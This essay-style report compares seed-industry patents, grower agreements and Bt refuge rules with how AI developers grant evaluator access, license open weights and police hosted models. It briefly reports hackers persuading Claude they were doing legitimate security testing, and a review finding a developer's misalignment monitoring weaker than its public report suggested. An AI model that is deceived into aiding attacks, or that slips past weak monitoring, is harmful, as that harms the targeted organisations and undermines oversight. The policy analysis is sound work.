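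The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. In 2024 researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harms. The office declined to recommend one, mainly because it concluded that the obstacles came from developers' terms and their control of accounts. An exemption would not oblige a developer to restore an account. A law that only protected testers from being sued would have the same limit, though it would still help researchers who feared legal costs more than the loss of access.

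The European Union has gone further through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most powerful models, as part of monitoring after release. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Evaluators must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, but this should not normally delay publication by more than thirty business days.

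OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, although it must publish them. These terms are better for testers than ordinary terms of service because they forbid retaliation and limit delay. A researcher the developer turned down would still be an ordinary customer.

### What European regulators may see

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give the European Commission's AI Office technical documentation on request, covering matters such as a model's design, training process and testing. Developers must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Many open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the Act treats them as posing systemic risk.

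Members of the public can order Corteva's deposited seed and check its DNA against the patent, but they can't obtain a developer's documentation from the AI Office. They receive only a summary of the training data. The documentation also contains the developer's own account of its tests, as the companies' submissions to the EPA did in 2009, so a regulator that relied on these documents alone would face the problem that the entomologists described.

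The Act therefore lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the model's interface or by other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. This power is the closest counterpart to a right to read a hosted model, but it belongs to the regulator, and outside scientists can use it only if the Commission appoints them.

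The EU's Digital Services Act could also serve as a template for giving researchers such a right. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it can't choose the researcher. Extending this procedure to AI models would be harder because their weights are more valuable and easier to misuse than most platform data. It could still work for giving researchers access to a model's outputs or letting them run tests on the developer's computers.

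### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, leading developers began to offer selected evaluators much deeper access than the public has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

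In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

The table compares these arrangements with the others in this section. The promises are recent, so outsiders can't yet know how the companies will use their powers to redact or delay.

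| Kind of access | Who decides who gets it | What the owner may do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited seed | Anyone may order it by accepting the depository's terms | Nothing, though the terms limit transfer and commercial use |
| University licence for seed on sale | The seed company, by agreement with the university | Nothing, under the 2009 principles |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
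| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Redact confidential information and request delay |
| Evaluators under the EU code | The developer, using published criteria | Delay publication, normally for no more than thirty business days |
| Evaluation under the AI Act | The European Commission | No veto, though the Commission must protect trade secrets |

The power to redact matters because outside scientists can't judge what is missing from a public report. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report. METR broadly agreed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

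The episode is also the best evidence for access by invitation. METR saw material that no customer could have seen and still published serious criticism. A right open to everyone could not include that material, because strangers with employee-like access could steal the weights or learn how to defeat the safeguards. Owners therefore have a legitimate reason to choose testers carefully, and some redactions protect the public as well as the owner.

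Invited evaluators still have reasons for caution that someone ordering seed from ATCC does not. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about the next invitation, much as the entomologists worried about their next supply of seed. Competition among evaluators could add to this worry if developers favour the gentler ones. Even an owner that can't veto a report may be able to narrow the agreed scope or decline to renew the agreement.

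Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, because the law gives the regulator a right to inspect it. METR and the other groups work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies agreed to admit them, as Syngenta once agreed to let Ostlie test its maize.

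## Did control through licences make the technology safer?

When entomologists complained in 2009 that seed companies' agreements blocked their research, the companies replied, correctly, that the agreements also made farmers follow government planting rules. The EPA has no direct power over how a farmer plants insect-resistant maize, so it requires the companies to impose its rules by contract. The results are good evidence of how well a technology's owner can do a regulator's work. Some AI developers attempt something similar by releasing model weights under licences that forbid harmful uses.

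### How a refuge works

Bt crops contain genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium, and make proteins that kill certain insects that eat them. American maize growers used 0.21 pounds of insecticide an acre just before Bt maize arrived and 0.02 pounds in 2010, according to *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. If insects become resistant to the proteins, every farmer loses this protection, including organic growers who spray the bacterium itself.

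A large insect population usually includes a few insects that can survive the toxin. Insects carry two copies of each gene. If one copy in a thousand of a particular gene gives resistance, about one insect in a million (0.001 × 0.001) has two resistant copies, and about two in a thousand have one. If resistance is recessive, only insects with two copies survive on Bt plants. Where farmers plant nothing but Bt maize, these survivors can mate only with each other, and all their offspring are resistant.

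A refuge is an area of ordinary plants near the Bt crop. Susceptible insects survive there in large numbers, so a rare resistant insect will almost certainly mate with one of them. Their offspring have only one copy of the resistance gene, so they die if they feed on Bt plants.

Let q be the resistant share of gene copies and f the share of the crop that is refuge. In a simple model with random mating, while q is small, each generation raises it by a proportion of about

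q × (1 − f) / f

With q at 0.001 and a 20 percent refuge, the increase is only 0.4 percent a generation, so resistance would be almost as rare after six generations as at the start. But the refuge works this well only if the plants make enough toxin to kill insects with one resistant copy. If a quarter of those insects survive on Bt plants, the share of resistant copies roughly doubles every generation despite the refuge, rising from one in a thousand to about six in a hundred after six generations.

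### A government rule in a private contract

The EPA requires a plan for delaying resistance before a company can sell a Bt crop. The EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* sets out the current rules. Farmers in the Corn Belt, the main maize region, must plant a 20 percent refuge for maize with a single toxin. In cotton-growing areas, the refuge for caterpillar-resistant maize must be 50 percent, because the corn earworm also feeds on Bt cotton and can meet the toxin in both crops in one season. Maize with two or more toxins against the same pest needs only a 5 percent refuge in the Corn Belt, since an insect must resist all of them to survive.

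The refuge must also be close enough for the insects to meet. Half a mile is close enough for caterpillar pests, whose adults are moths, but a refuge for rootworms must be beside or inside the Bt field.

The companies write these rules into their grower agreements, explain them to farmers, commission a yearly survey and inspect some farms. A farmer who breaks the rules gets a warning letter, more instruction and another visit. After two consecutive years of violations, the farmer can lose access to that company's Bt seed for a season. The EPA tells farmers that its rootworm requirements apply to the companies, so a farmer who ignores them mainly risks penalties from the seller.

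The companies also had some influence over the rules. *Monsanto (Still) Denies Superinsect Problem, Despite Evidence* (Mother Jones, 2011) reports that an independent panel convened by the EPA recommended a 50 percent refuge for rootworm-resistant maize, but that the agency accepted 20 percent in 2003 after pressure from Monsanto. The magazine is hostile to the company. The panel's caution was reasonable, though a larger refuge would have exposed more of each farmer's crop to the pest. If a quarter of insects with one copy of the resistance gene survive, the resistant share grows by about a quarter each generation with a 50 percent refuge and doubles with a 20 percent refuge.

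### What the compliance reports found

Nearly all farmers appeared to comply at first. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe, 2009) analysed the industry's own reports, which the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, obtained through a freedom of information request. The table gives the share of surveyed Bt maize farmers who met each requirement.

| Year | Pest the maize resists | Refuge large enough | Refuge close enough |
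|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Corn borer | 92% | 93% |
| 2006 | Corn borer | 89% | 96% |
| 2006 | Rootworm | 89% | 82% |
| 2006 | Both | 78% | 92% |
| 2008 | Corn borer | 78% | 88% |
| 2008 | Rootworm | 74% | 63% |
| 2008 | Both | 72% | 66% |

The industry switched from telephone to internet surveys in 2007, which may explain part of the fall in reported compliance. But the companies also found less compliance when they visited farms, where the rate among growers of borer-resistant maize fell from 95 percent in 2004 to 86 percent in 2008. Over much the same period, Bt maize spread from 35 to 57 percent of American maize acreage, so fewer farmers had a neighbour whose ordinary maize could serve as an accidental refuge. Jaffe estimated that the area planted in breach of the rules grew from 2.3 million acres in 2005 to 13.2 million in 2008, about as much as Iowa's maize crop.

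The early figures were probably too high. CSPI's *Planting Trouble Update*, which used government crop data, found that 15 percent of Bt maize farms had planted no refuge at all. Among farms with less than 200 acres of maize, the share was almost 28 percent. Farmers may have told the industry's telephone interviewers what they thought the seller wanted to hear.

The EPA Office of Inspector General calculated from the industry's reports that compliance averaged 75 percent from 2011 to 2014. The EPA did not publish the reports, and it told the inspector general that it did not verify the data. A list from the EPA (2024) runs to 2021 but identifies each report only by number. To read one, a person must file a request, and the agency checks that they do not represent a multinational pesticide producer. Summaries of some reports are public.

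### The seller as inspector

Between 2003 and 2007 the companies' farm visits found 541 significant violations, but the companies reported cutting off only three growers. They said the other first-time violators had corrected the problem by the following year, but outsiders could not check this. The companies also kept their definition of "significant" confidential, arguing that farmers would otherwise break the rules just below the threshold.

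Monsanto filed 145 lawsuits against farmers who saved seed, pursuing them much harder than farmers who skipped the refuge. That count covers a longer period and includes crops other than maize, but the difference fits the company's incentives. Monsanto loses a sale when a farmer saves seed, whereas a farmer who skips the refuge buys more Bt seed, and cutting that farmer off would send a good customer to a competitor.

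The best argument for relying on the seller is that it also loses when its product stops working. A company that sold Bt seed to every farmer in a region would bear much of the cost of resistance, while a single farmer bears almost none. But four companies sold Bt maize, some with similar toxins, so resistance that developed on the farms of one company's customers could also make another company's seed less effective. Patents also expire, so a company gains little from a trait that still works after twenty-five years.

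Jaffe proposed changes that would have improved these incentives. Independent inspectors would visit farms, companies would offer discounts on refuge seed, and the EPA would fine companies or restrict their sales if too many customers broke the rules. Companies would keep their contracts with farmers but would have a financial reason to enforce them.

*Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* describes how checks on Bt maize differed between Spain and Portugal. In Spain the seller relied on a questionnaire, and eight of the 204 surveyed farmers who had to plant a refuge admitted that they had not. In Portugal government inspectors visited ten farms and found full compliance. The inspectors, unlike the seller, had no financial interest in selling the seed, but ten farms are too few to show that public inspection works better.

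### Resistant rootworms in Iowa

The compliance system failed to report the first known rootworm resistance to Bt maize, which Aaron Gassmann's team found in Iowa. *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) reported that 52 percent of larvae from four badly damaged fields survived on plants with the toxin, compared with 17 percent of larvae from five other fields, after adjusting for deaths on ordinary maize. Survival was higher among larvae from fields where farmers had grown the trait for more years, and all four damaged fields had carried it for at least three years in a row.

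The researchers suggested that resistance developed because only about half of the Bt maize in the Midwest met the refuge rules and because the toxin dose was too low to make resistance recessive. They did not ask the farmers about refuges, so the study doesn't show that rule-breaking caused the resistance. Farmers who planted every required refuge might still have bred resistant beetles within a decade or so, as the doubling example suggests. The refuge rules also let a farmer plant the same trait in the same field every year.

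The company's response is better evidence against letting a seller police its own product. The inspector general's report found that companies had not told the EPA about the Iowa resistance and then denied the researcher's findings. The EPA required a plan for containing resistance only after it was confirmed, and the company that sold the trait disputed that it had occurred. By the time the company conceded, the growing season was over and a plan could no longer help. Farmers and scientists had no direct way to report problems to the agency, and one person who called a company about unusual damage found it uninterested.

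The inspector general recommended a direct reporting channel, plans prepared in advance and a standard test for resistance. The EPA broadly agreed, though it let companies choose among three tests and standardised how to interpret the results.

### Refuge seed in the bag

The companies improved compliance mostly by changing the product. A "refuge in the bag" is a mixture of Bt and ordinary seed, so a farmer who plants it cannot leave out the refuge. The University of Illinois reported that the first such product contained 90 percent Bt seed and 10 percent ordinary seed. The share of surveyed growers who planted only mixed seed rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 47 percent in 2014, according to the Oklahoma Farm Report (2015).

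The seed mixture is a built-in limit, like sterile seed, but much milder. The farmer loses a little protection from insects but can conveniently plant one kind of seed. However, larvae can move between plants, and one that starts on an ordinary plant and then eats a little Bt maize gets a low dose, which favours insects with one copy of a resistance gene.

Mixed seed has not solved the problem in the South. Texas A&M's *Refuge Requirements for Texas Bt Corn Targeted at Caterpillar Pests* (2025) explains that the ordinary kernels in the bag do not count as a refuge there, so growers must still plant a separate block. *Yield analysis and corn earworm feeding in Bt and non-Bt corn hybrids* (Reisig and Heiniger, 2024) reports that most growers in the cotton states do not plant the required 20 percent, partly because they believe that ordinary hybrids yield less. Farmers may also have trouble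 buying good ordinary seed. In some Illinois counties, 40 percent of farmers lacked access to it, according to research that Mother Jones cited in 2011. The seller therefore controls both the refuge rule and much of the ordinary seed that farmers need to follow it.

Companies also bundle traits. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) describes a study of twelve years of trials in ten states. Between 2014 and 2016, rootworms reduced yields by about 47.5 bushels an acre in western states, where farmers often grow maize year after year, and by 8.5 bushels in eastern states, where more farmers rotate crops. Farmers in both regions planted rootworm-resistant maize at similar rates, partly because the best hybrids came with the trait whether farmers needed it or not. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant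 maize in the US Corn Belt* reports the study's estimate that this overuse cost American farmers $1.6 billion.

The 2021 review *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* reports that rootworms in the field have developed resistance to every available Bt trait. In *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, Tabashnik and Carriere (2025) count at least 31 cases in which resistance has reduced the benefits of a Bt crop. The EPA has begun phasing out maize that targets rootworms with a single toxin. In a similar framework for moths, the EPA (2021) revised its definition of resistance and its rules on monitoring and withdrawing products.

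Refuges were more successful against the European corn borer, which has remained largely susceptible in the Corn Belt since farmers there began growing Bt maize in 1996. The same companies used similar contracts for both pests, but the plants' dose of toxin against the borer was high enough to make resistance nearly recessive. The borer refuges therefore worked despite considerable noncompliance, while the rootworm refuges would have had difficulty preventing resistance even if every farmer had complied.

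### Unapproved seed in India and Brazil

In 2001 bollworms ruined much of the cotton in the Indian state of Gujarat, but a hybrid called Navbharat 151 survived. Tests showed it contained Monsanto's Bt gene, which India had not yet approved. Navbharat Seeds, a small local company, had been selling the hybrid without telling regulators about the gene, and farmers had planted roughly 10,000 hectares. The national approval committee ordered officials to destroy the crop. Farmers resisted, the state government was reluctant to force them, and much of the cotton had already gone to market. In March 2002 the committee approved three Bt hybrids from Mahyco, Monsanto's Indian partner.

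Approval did not end the unapproved trade. Small breeders crossed Navbharat 151 with other lines and sold the offspring cheaply. The political scientist Ronald Herring called these seeds "stealth seeds". Monsanto had no Indian patent on the gene, so it could not sue these breeders for infringement. The government had a biosafety law but would have had to enforce it against thousands of small farmers.

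Approved seed came with a packet of ordinary cotton seed and a rule that farmers plant it as a refuge, while unapproved seed usually came with neither. This made less difference than it should have, because most buyers of approved seed did not plant the refuge either. In 2010 Monsanto reported that pink bollworms in parts of Gujarat had become resistant to its first Bt toxin.

In Arizona, where most cotton growers planted refuges, the same insect remained susceptible to the same toxin for a decade. A programme that released sterile moths then replaced the refuges. This comparison is evidence for refuges, but not necessarily for licences. Indian farms are much smaller, which makes a separate refuge more costly, and Indian cotton often stays in the field longer, which gives the insects more time to breed.

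Brazil's national biosafety commission cleared Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans in 1998, but consumer and environmental groups won a court order blocking them until the government had a study of their environmental effects. Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul planted them anyway, using seed smuggled from Argentina. By 2003 Roundup Ready soybeans probably made up most of the state's soy. The government issued temporary decrees that let farmers sell that year's harvest and replant saved seed. Congress made the approval permanent in the biosafety law of 2005.

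Monsanto had no grower agreements with these farmers, so it collected royalties through the grain buyers. Farmers who declared their beans as Roundup Ready paid a fee on delivery, and those whose undeclared beans tested positive paid more. Farmers' unions argued that Brazil's plant variety law allowed them to replant without paying. The Superior Court of Justice ruled for Monsanto in 2019, holding that this exception did not apply to patents.

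The royalty system let Monsanto collect payment but did not improve safety. A test at the grain elevator can detect the gene in a bean, but it can't show how the farmer grew the bean or which weeds now survive the weedkiller. In both countries the government's ban failed because farmers wanted the seed and could grow more of it themselves. A company's contracts would have worked no better, since nobody had signed them.

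### Use restrictions on models

A use restriction is a licence clause that forbids certain uses of a model, such as surveillance or weapons work. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the nearly 650,000 that had licences, 12.1 percent restricted uses and 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use. Restrictions are more common on popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found a use policy for 21.2 percent of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

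McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that helped developers assemble a licence from 25 standard clauses, ten of them compulsory. Developers used it to create more than 300 licences. They most often chose clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware, and rarely chose those on warfare or bodily injury. The researchers suspect that developers considered physical harm unlikely from a model that mostly writes text.

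Hardly anyone checks whether users obey the licences. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software can find where someone has used a model's code, but it can't easily tell whether that person is using the model to harass someone. They suggest public complaint forums and hidden marks in a model's output. The marks would help trace a harmful image to a model, but an investigator would still have to find the person who made it.

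Some usage policies would be hard to enforce even against a user whom the developer had identified. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2 percent of the 500 most downloaded models, most of them released under the Apache licence. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the model cards mention it. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user never saw or accepted, and the Apache licence already permits the conduct that the policy forbids.

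Meta's licence forbids military use of Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little about it. Days later Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. That was a defensible choice for an American company, but a rule that Meta can waive for users it favours is a weak way to protect the public.

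### What a server can do that a licence cannot

A company that hosts a model can see how customers use it. It can refuse requests, close accounts, and improve its safeguards for all users at once. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It closed the accounts and notified the targets. If the hackers had downloaded the model's weights instead, the developer would probably have learned of the attack only from the victims, and could not have stopped them using the model.

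Hosting is similar in effect to refuge seed in the bag, since the customer doesn't have to choose to comply. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because mixed seed needs no supervision after the sale, while a hosted service has to read or automatically scan what customers write, which reduces their privacy. Monitoring also misses some misuse. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blamed on Chinese developers show how easily a banned customer can return. Someone whose account is permanently closed can also switch to an open-weight model.

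A model card is a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and risks. Of the 500 most downloaded models, 498 had a card and 376 included some safety information. Much of this information was too vague to use. For example, a card might warn that the model may produce harmful content but not describe what the developer had tested. Cards also seldom disclose which other models supplied training data or feedback, so a company that builds on a model can't tell where the model's safety behaviour came from.

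A model card gives the next developer information but doesn't bind them, so they can fine-tune the model and publish the new version without the original warnings. The researchers who surveyed the cards therefore propose a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached, and a standard card that records which earlier models a model is based on. They also want hosting sites to make users acknowledge safety information before downloading, and to remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

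The proposal for hosting sites is the most practical. Monsanto reached Brazilian farmers who had signed nothing because almost all of them sold through a small number of grain buyers. Hugging Face is in a similar position for open-weight models, as are the cloud companies that run the largest ones. However, farmers still had to sell smuggled beans through those buyers to make money, while people can download weights from a torrent, as happened with LLaMA, and run a small model at home.

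### Who should enforce safety rules

Owners can sometimes enforce a safety rule before any government can. The EPA would have needed new powers and many inspectors to oversee every maize farm, while the seed companies already had a contract with each buyer. An owner may also insist on limits that a government opposes. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

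But an owner can drop a restriction whenever it becomes inconvenient. The developer of Stable Diffusion moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek restricted how people could use its V3 model but not R1, which it released soon afterwards. Neither change depended on whether the models had become safer. Nobody outside the company has a right to enforce the restriction, so the people it protects cannot stop the company from removing it.

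California's AI Transparency Act is closest to the EPA's method because it works through developers' licences. It improves on the refuge rules by also placing a duty directly on the customer. The EPA could have gained much of the same benefit by inspecting a random sample of farms itself and penalising companies whose customers complied poorly. The contracts delivered the rule tolerably well, but the EPA relied on the sellers to measure their own success.

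This method suits hosted models, whose owners can act on what they learn, but it works poorly for open-weight models. A developer can't withdraw a released file, and holding developers responsible for every later user would mostly discourage release. For these models, governments need rules that bind the user directly. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses whatever the model's licence allows, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. The San Francisco City Attorney's suit over fake sexual images also relied on public law, so the city did not need to prove that anyone had accepted a licence.

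## Did stronger rights bring better seed, and at what price?

Companies wanted patents and grower agreements mainly to make farmers buy new seed every year, though the agreements also had safety as a secondary purpose. Companies argued that the money would pay for better varieties. The evidence supports that argument fairly well for patents and poorly for plant variety certificates, which gave weaker protection. Farmers also paid much more for seed, though patents were only one of the reasons.

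### When a right is worth granting

A patent lets a company charge far more for seed than it costs to produce. The prospect of that income may persuade the company to breed varieties it would otherwise have left alone. But farmers also pay more for varieties that breeders would have released anyway, and some farmers do without them. The American economist William Nordhaus analysed this trade-off in 1969. In a rough version of the test, a right is worth granting if

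n × v > m × d × T

Here n is the number of extra varieties the right brings about, and v is the value of each after research costs. On the loss side, m is the number of varieties breeders would have released anyway, d is the yearly value of the uses that the higher price prevents for each of those varieties, and T is the number of years the right lasts.

Suppose a twenty-year patent leads to ten extra varieties worth $5 million each, but reduces the use of twenty other varieties, at a loss of $200,000 per variety per year. The gain is $50 million and the loss over twenty years is $80 million, so the patent does more harm than good. A ten-year patent would halve the loss, and would do more good than harm if it still led to at least nine extra varieties.

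The formula leaves out the extra money that farmers pay for seed they still buy, because it goes to the seed company and isn't lost to society as a whole. Farmers do lose that money, so a right can pass the test and still leave them worse off if the higher price costs them more than they gain from better seed.

### What happened after 1985

The quantity n is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe which varieties companies would have bred without patents. In *Flowers of Invention*, the MIT economist Moscona (2026) estimated the effect of patents by comparing crops before and after *Ex parte Hibberd*, the 1985 ruling that allowed ordinary patents on crops grown from seed.

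The ruling mattered much more for wheat than for maize. Maize breeders already had natural protection, since farmers buy new hybrid seed each year to keep the yield. Wheat breeders had almost none, and in 1982 American farmers planted over 90 percent of their wheat land with saved seed, compared with 5 percent of their maize land. If patents encourage breeding, the number of new wheat varieties should have grown faster than the number of new maize varieties after 1985.

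Companies choose which hybrids to develop, so Moscona sorted crops by flower structure, which companies could not influence, instead of by whether hybrids existed. Wheat, barley, beans and carrots have male and female parts in the same flower, which makes large-scale crossing difficult or very expensive. Maize, spinach, squash and cucumbers have separate male and female flowers, so breeders can produce hybrids more easily. Moscona treated the first group as the crops that gained protection in 1985 and the second as the comparison.

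Moscona measured innovation by counting the varieties released each year for 113 crops from 1975 to 1995. The counts came from the US Department of Agriculture's Variety Name List, which the department keeps to prevent fraud in the seed trade. Patents could not be used because there were hardly any on crops before 1985.

Share prices suggest that patents were worth more to their owners on crops in the wheat group than on hybrids. After the Patent Office granted a patent on a crop in the wheat group, the owner's daily share returns over the next two days were about 0.6 percentage points higher than before the grant. Returns barely rose after grants of patents on hybrids or of plant variety certificates, which let farmers replant saved seed.

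To study the effects on farmers, Moscona used soil, climate and 1984 crop prices to estimate how much of each county's land was best suited to the newly protected crops, then compared counties within the same state. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of patents | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| New varieties | 119 percent more, relative to the comparison crops | Counts varieties whatever their quality |
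| Private research | Higher spending, with no clear change in public research | Omits projects that received no public money |
| Crop yields | 10 to 11 percent higher | Statistically weaker than the result for varieties |
| Spending on seed | About 10 percent higher where all the land suited newly protected crops than where none did | Measures spending, not price |
| Farmland values | 7.5 percent higher across the country in 2002, or about $80 billion | Assumes no effect where only the comparison crops suited the land |
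| Farm profits | Higher on average | Clear only in counties with the largest farms |

Moscona repeated the main conclusions in a revision of 10 September 2026.

The timing supports the result for varieties. Before 1985, breeders released more varieties of crops in the maize group than in the wheat group. The gap shrank by over a third in the late 1980s and had disappeared by the early 1990s, because releases in the wheat group rose. Moscona found a clear increase only for crops that farmers replant every year or two, which suggests that companies were responding to the chance of repeat sales.

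Land values are a good measure of the overall effect on farming because buyers pay for the profits they expect after the cost of seed. The rise in land values implies that better varieties were worth more than the extra spending on seed. But landowners receive that gain first, and many American farmers rent. A tenant could have paid more for both seed and rent.

### How far to trust the comparison

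Moscona's method measures the difference between crops, so it would show a gain even if companies had merely moved their breeders from maize to soybeans. Moscona answers that releases in the comparison group did not fall and that private spending on plant breeding grew nearly sixteenfold between 1960 and 2000, so companies did not have to take money from one crop to improve another. This answers the objection well for the number of varieties, but less well for the $80 billion, which would change if patents had also helped or harmed counties that grew only the comparison crops.

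Genetic engineering was also advancing at about the same time, but the count of varieties ends in 1995, before companies sold engineered crops widely. The county data run to 2002 and include the first years of engineered soybeans and cotton, but Moscona found similar results for a shorter period. In December 1985 Congress passed a farm law that paid farmers to take erodible land out of production. Much of that land was in wheat regions, where the payments could have raised land prices even without new varieties. Comparing counties within a state removes the effects of policies that applied equally across the state, but not of those that favoured particular crops.

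The crops and dates of later patents also make it hard to credit patents alone for a doubling of new varieties across so many crops by 1995. MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023), in *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*, a Department of Agriculture report, counted 17,208 utility patents on crop varieties and closely related inventions between 1976 and 2021. Maize and soybeans accounted for about two-thirds of them, while wheat had 361 and barley 34. Companies obtained the great majority after 2001, the year the Supreme Court upheld utility patents on plants in *J.E.M.* They may have invested earlier in expectation of protection they had not yet used, and soybeans and cotton may account for more of the effect than carrots. Leaving out the quarter of crops with the most new varieties reduces Moscona's estimate from 119 percent to about 76 percent, which is still large.

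Patents can also discourage later inventors, as economists have found in some other fields. The effect Moscona found lasted beyond the first decade, so patents probably did not stop breeding altogether. But a count of released varieties leaves out crosses that breeders avoided because someone else owned a parent variety.

### The weaker right

Plant variety certificates did less, at least for wheat. In *Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act on Wheat Genetic Improvement*, Alston and Venner (2000) found no sign that private companies had invested more in wheat breeding after the 1970 Act, and no increase in yields resulting from it in trials or farmers' fields. The share of American wheat land planted with private varieties did rise, from 3 percent in 1970 to about 30 percent in the 1990s. They concluded that companies used the certificates mainly as a marketing tool.

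*But are they Meritorious?* (2009) analysed wheat trials in Washington State and reached a different conclusion, that certificates appeared to have contributed to genetic improvement. Its argument relies heavily on the assumption that private non-hybrid varieties exist only because of the Act, and therefore credits the Act with their higher yields. But some companies might have bred wheat anyway to sell cleaner or more reliable seed. Both findings can still be true, because better private varieties in one state need not raise the national average, especially if they replace good public ones.

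Soybeans came closer to what people had hoped for from the 1970 Act, since private varieties gradually replaced public ones. But this change mainly shifts the cost of breeding from taxpayers to farmers, and does not by itself make farming more productive.

Comparisons across crops and countries favour stronger protection but are weaker evidence. *Impact of Intellectual Property Rights in the Seed Sector* (Hayes, Lence and Goggi, 2009) noted that maize yields had grown much faster than soybean yields in the United States, and that wheat yields had grown much faster in the EU than in the United States. American maize breeders and European wheat breeders could earn more from repeat sales or fees than American wheat breeders. But European farmers also had more reliable rain, used more fertiliser and received generous subsidies.

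Nationally, however, yields of major American crops grew by 1.17 percent a year from 1990 to 2009, down from 1.81 percent a year from 1936 to 1990, according to research that the economist Petra Moser cites. Stronger patents did not prevent this slowdown, but they may have made it milder, since farmers had already gained most of what they could from switching to hybrid maize and using more fertiliser. Still, Moscona's estimated yield effect of 10 to 11 percent over ten years is roughly 1 percent a year, almost as much as the whole growth rate after 1990. The estimate therefore looks high, though the periods and crops differ.

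### What farmers paid

Between 1990 and 2020, the average price of seed in the United States rose by 270 percent while crop prices rose by 56 percent, according to MacDonald and colleagues. Seed prices for maize, soybeans and cotton, which are now mostly genetically modified, rose by 463 percent. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, they peaked in 2014 at 639 percent above the 1990 level.

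The department has given inconsistent figures for the rise in the price of all seed. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald 2023) gives 170 percent in its highlights and 270 percent in its main text. Even the lower figure is three times the rise in crop prices.

Farmers got better seed for their money. Insect-resistant maize needs less insecticide, and herbicide-tolerant soybeans need less ploughing. MacDonald and colleagues cite an estimate that engineered traits in maize and soybeans added more than $5 billion a year to the American economy, with 44 percent going to farmers and 56 percent to seed companies. So the average farmer probably gained. Seed prices had also jumped in the 1940s and 1950s, long before companies could patent a crop variety, as farmers bought hybrid maize for its higher yields.

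High prices pay for some research, but most of the extra revenue goes elsewhere. The seven largest seed companies, including the firms they absorbed, raised their yearly research spending on crops from under $2 billion in 1990 to over $7 billion in 2014. They consistently spent about 10 percent of their revenue from seed and farm chemicals on research, so only about ten cents of each extra dollar went into new products, and the rest covered production, marketing, regulatory costs and profit.

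### Patents, mergers and regulation

In 2015 six companies dominated the world market for seed and farm chemicals: BASF, Bayer, Dow Chemical, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta. By 2018 the Chinese state company ChemChina had bought Syngenta, Bayer had bought Monsanto, and Dow and DuPont had merged. Dow and DuPont then put their farm businesses into a new company, Corteva. These deals left four large firms. Regulators made the companies sell some businesses first, and Bayer's soybean and vegetable seed went to BASF, which had sold little seed before.

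Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for 72 percent of American maize land and 66 percent of soybean land in 2018–20. In 2000–03 the two largest sellers made 47 percent of maize seed sales and 42 percent of soybean seed sales. Bloomberg Law's *Corteva Seed-Tech Case Draws DOJ Caution on Broad Patent Rights* (2026) reported that the Justice Department described the market for both crops as highly concentrated in May 2026.

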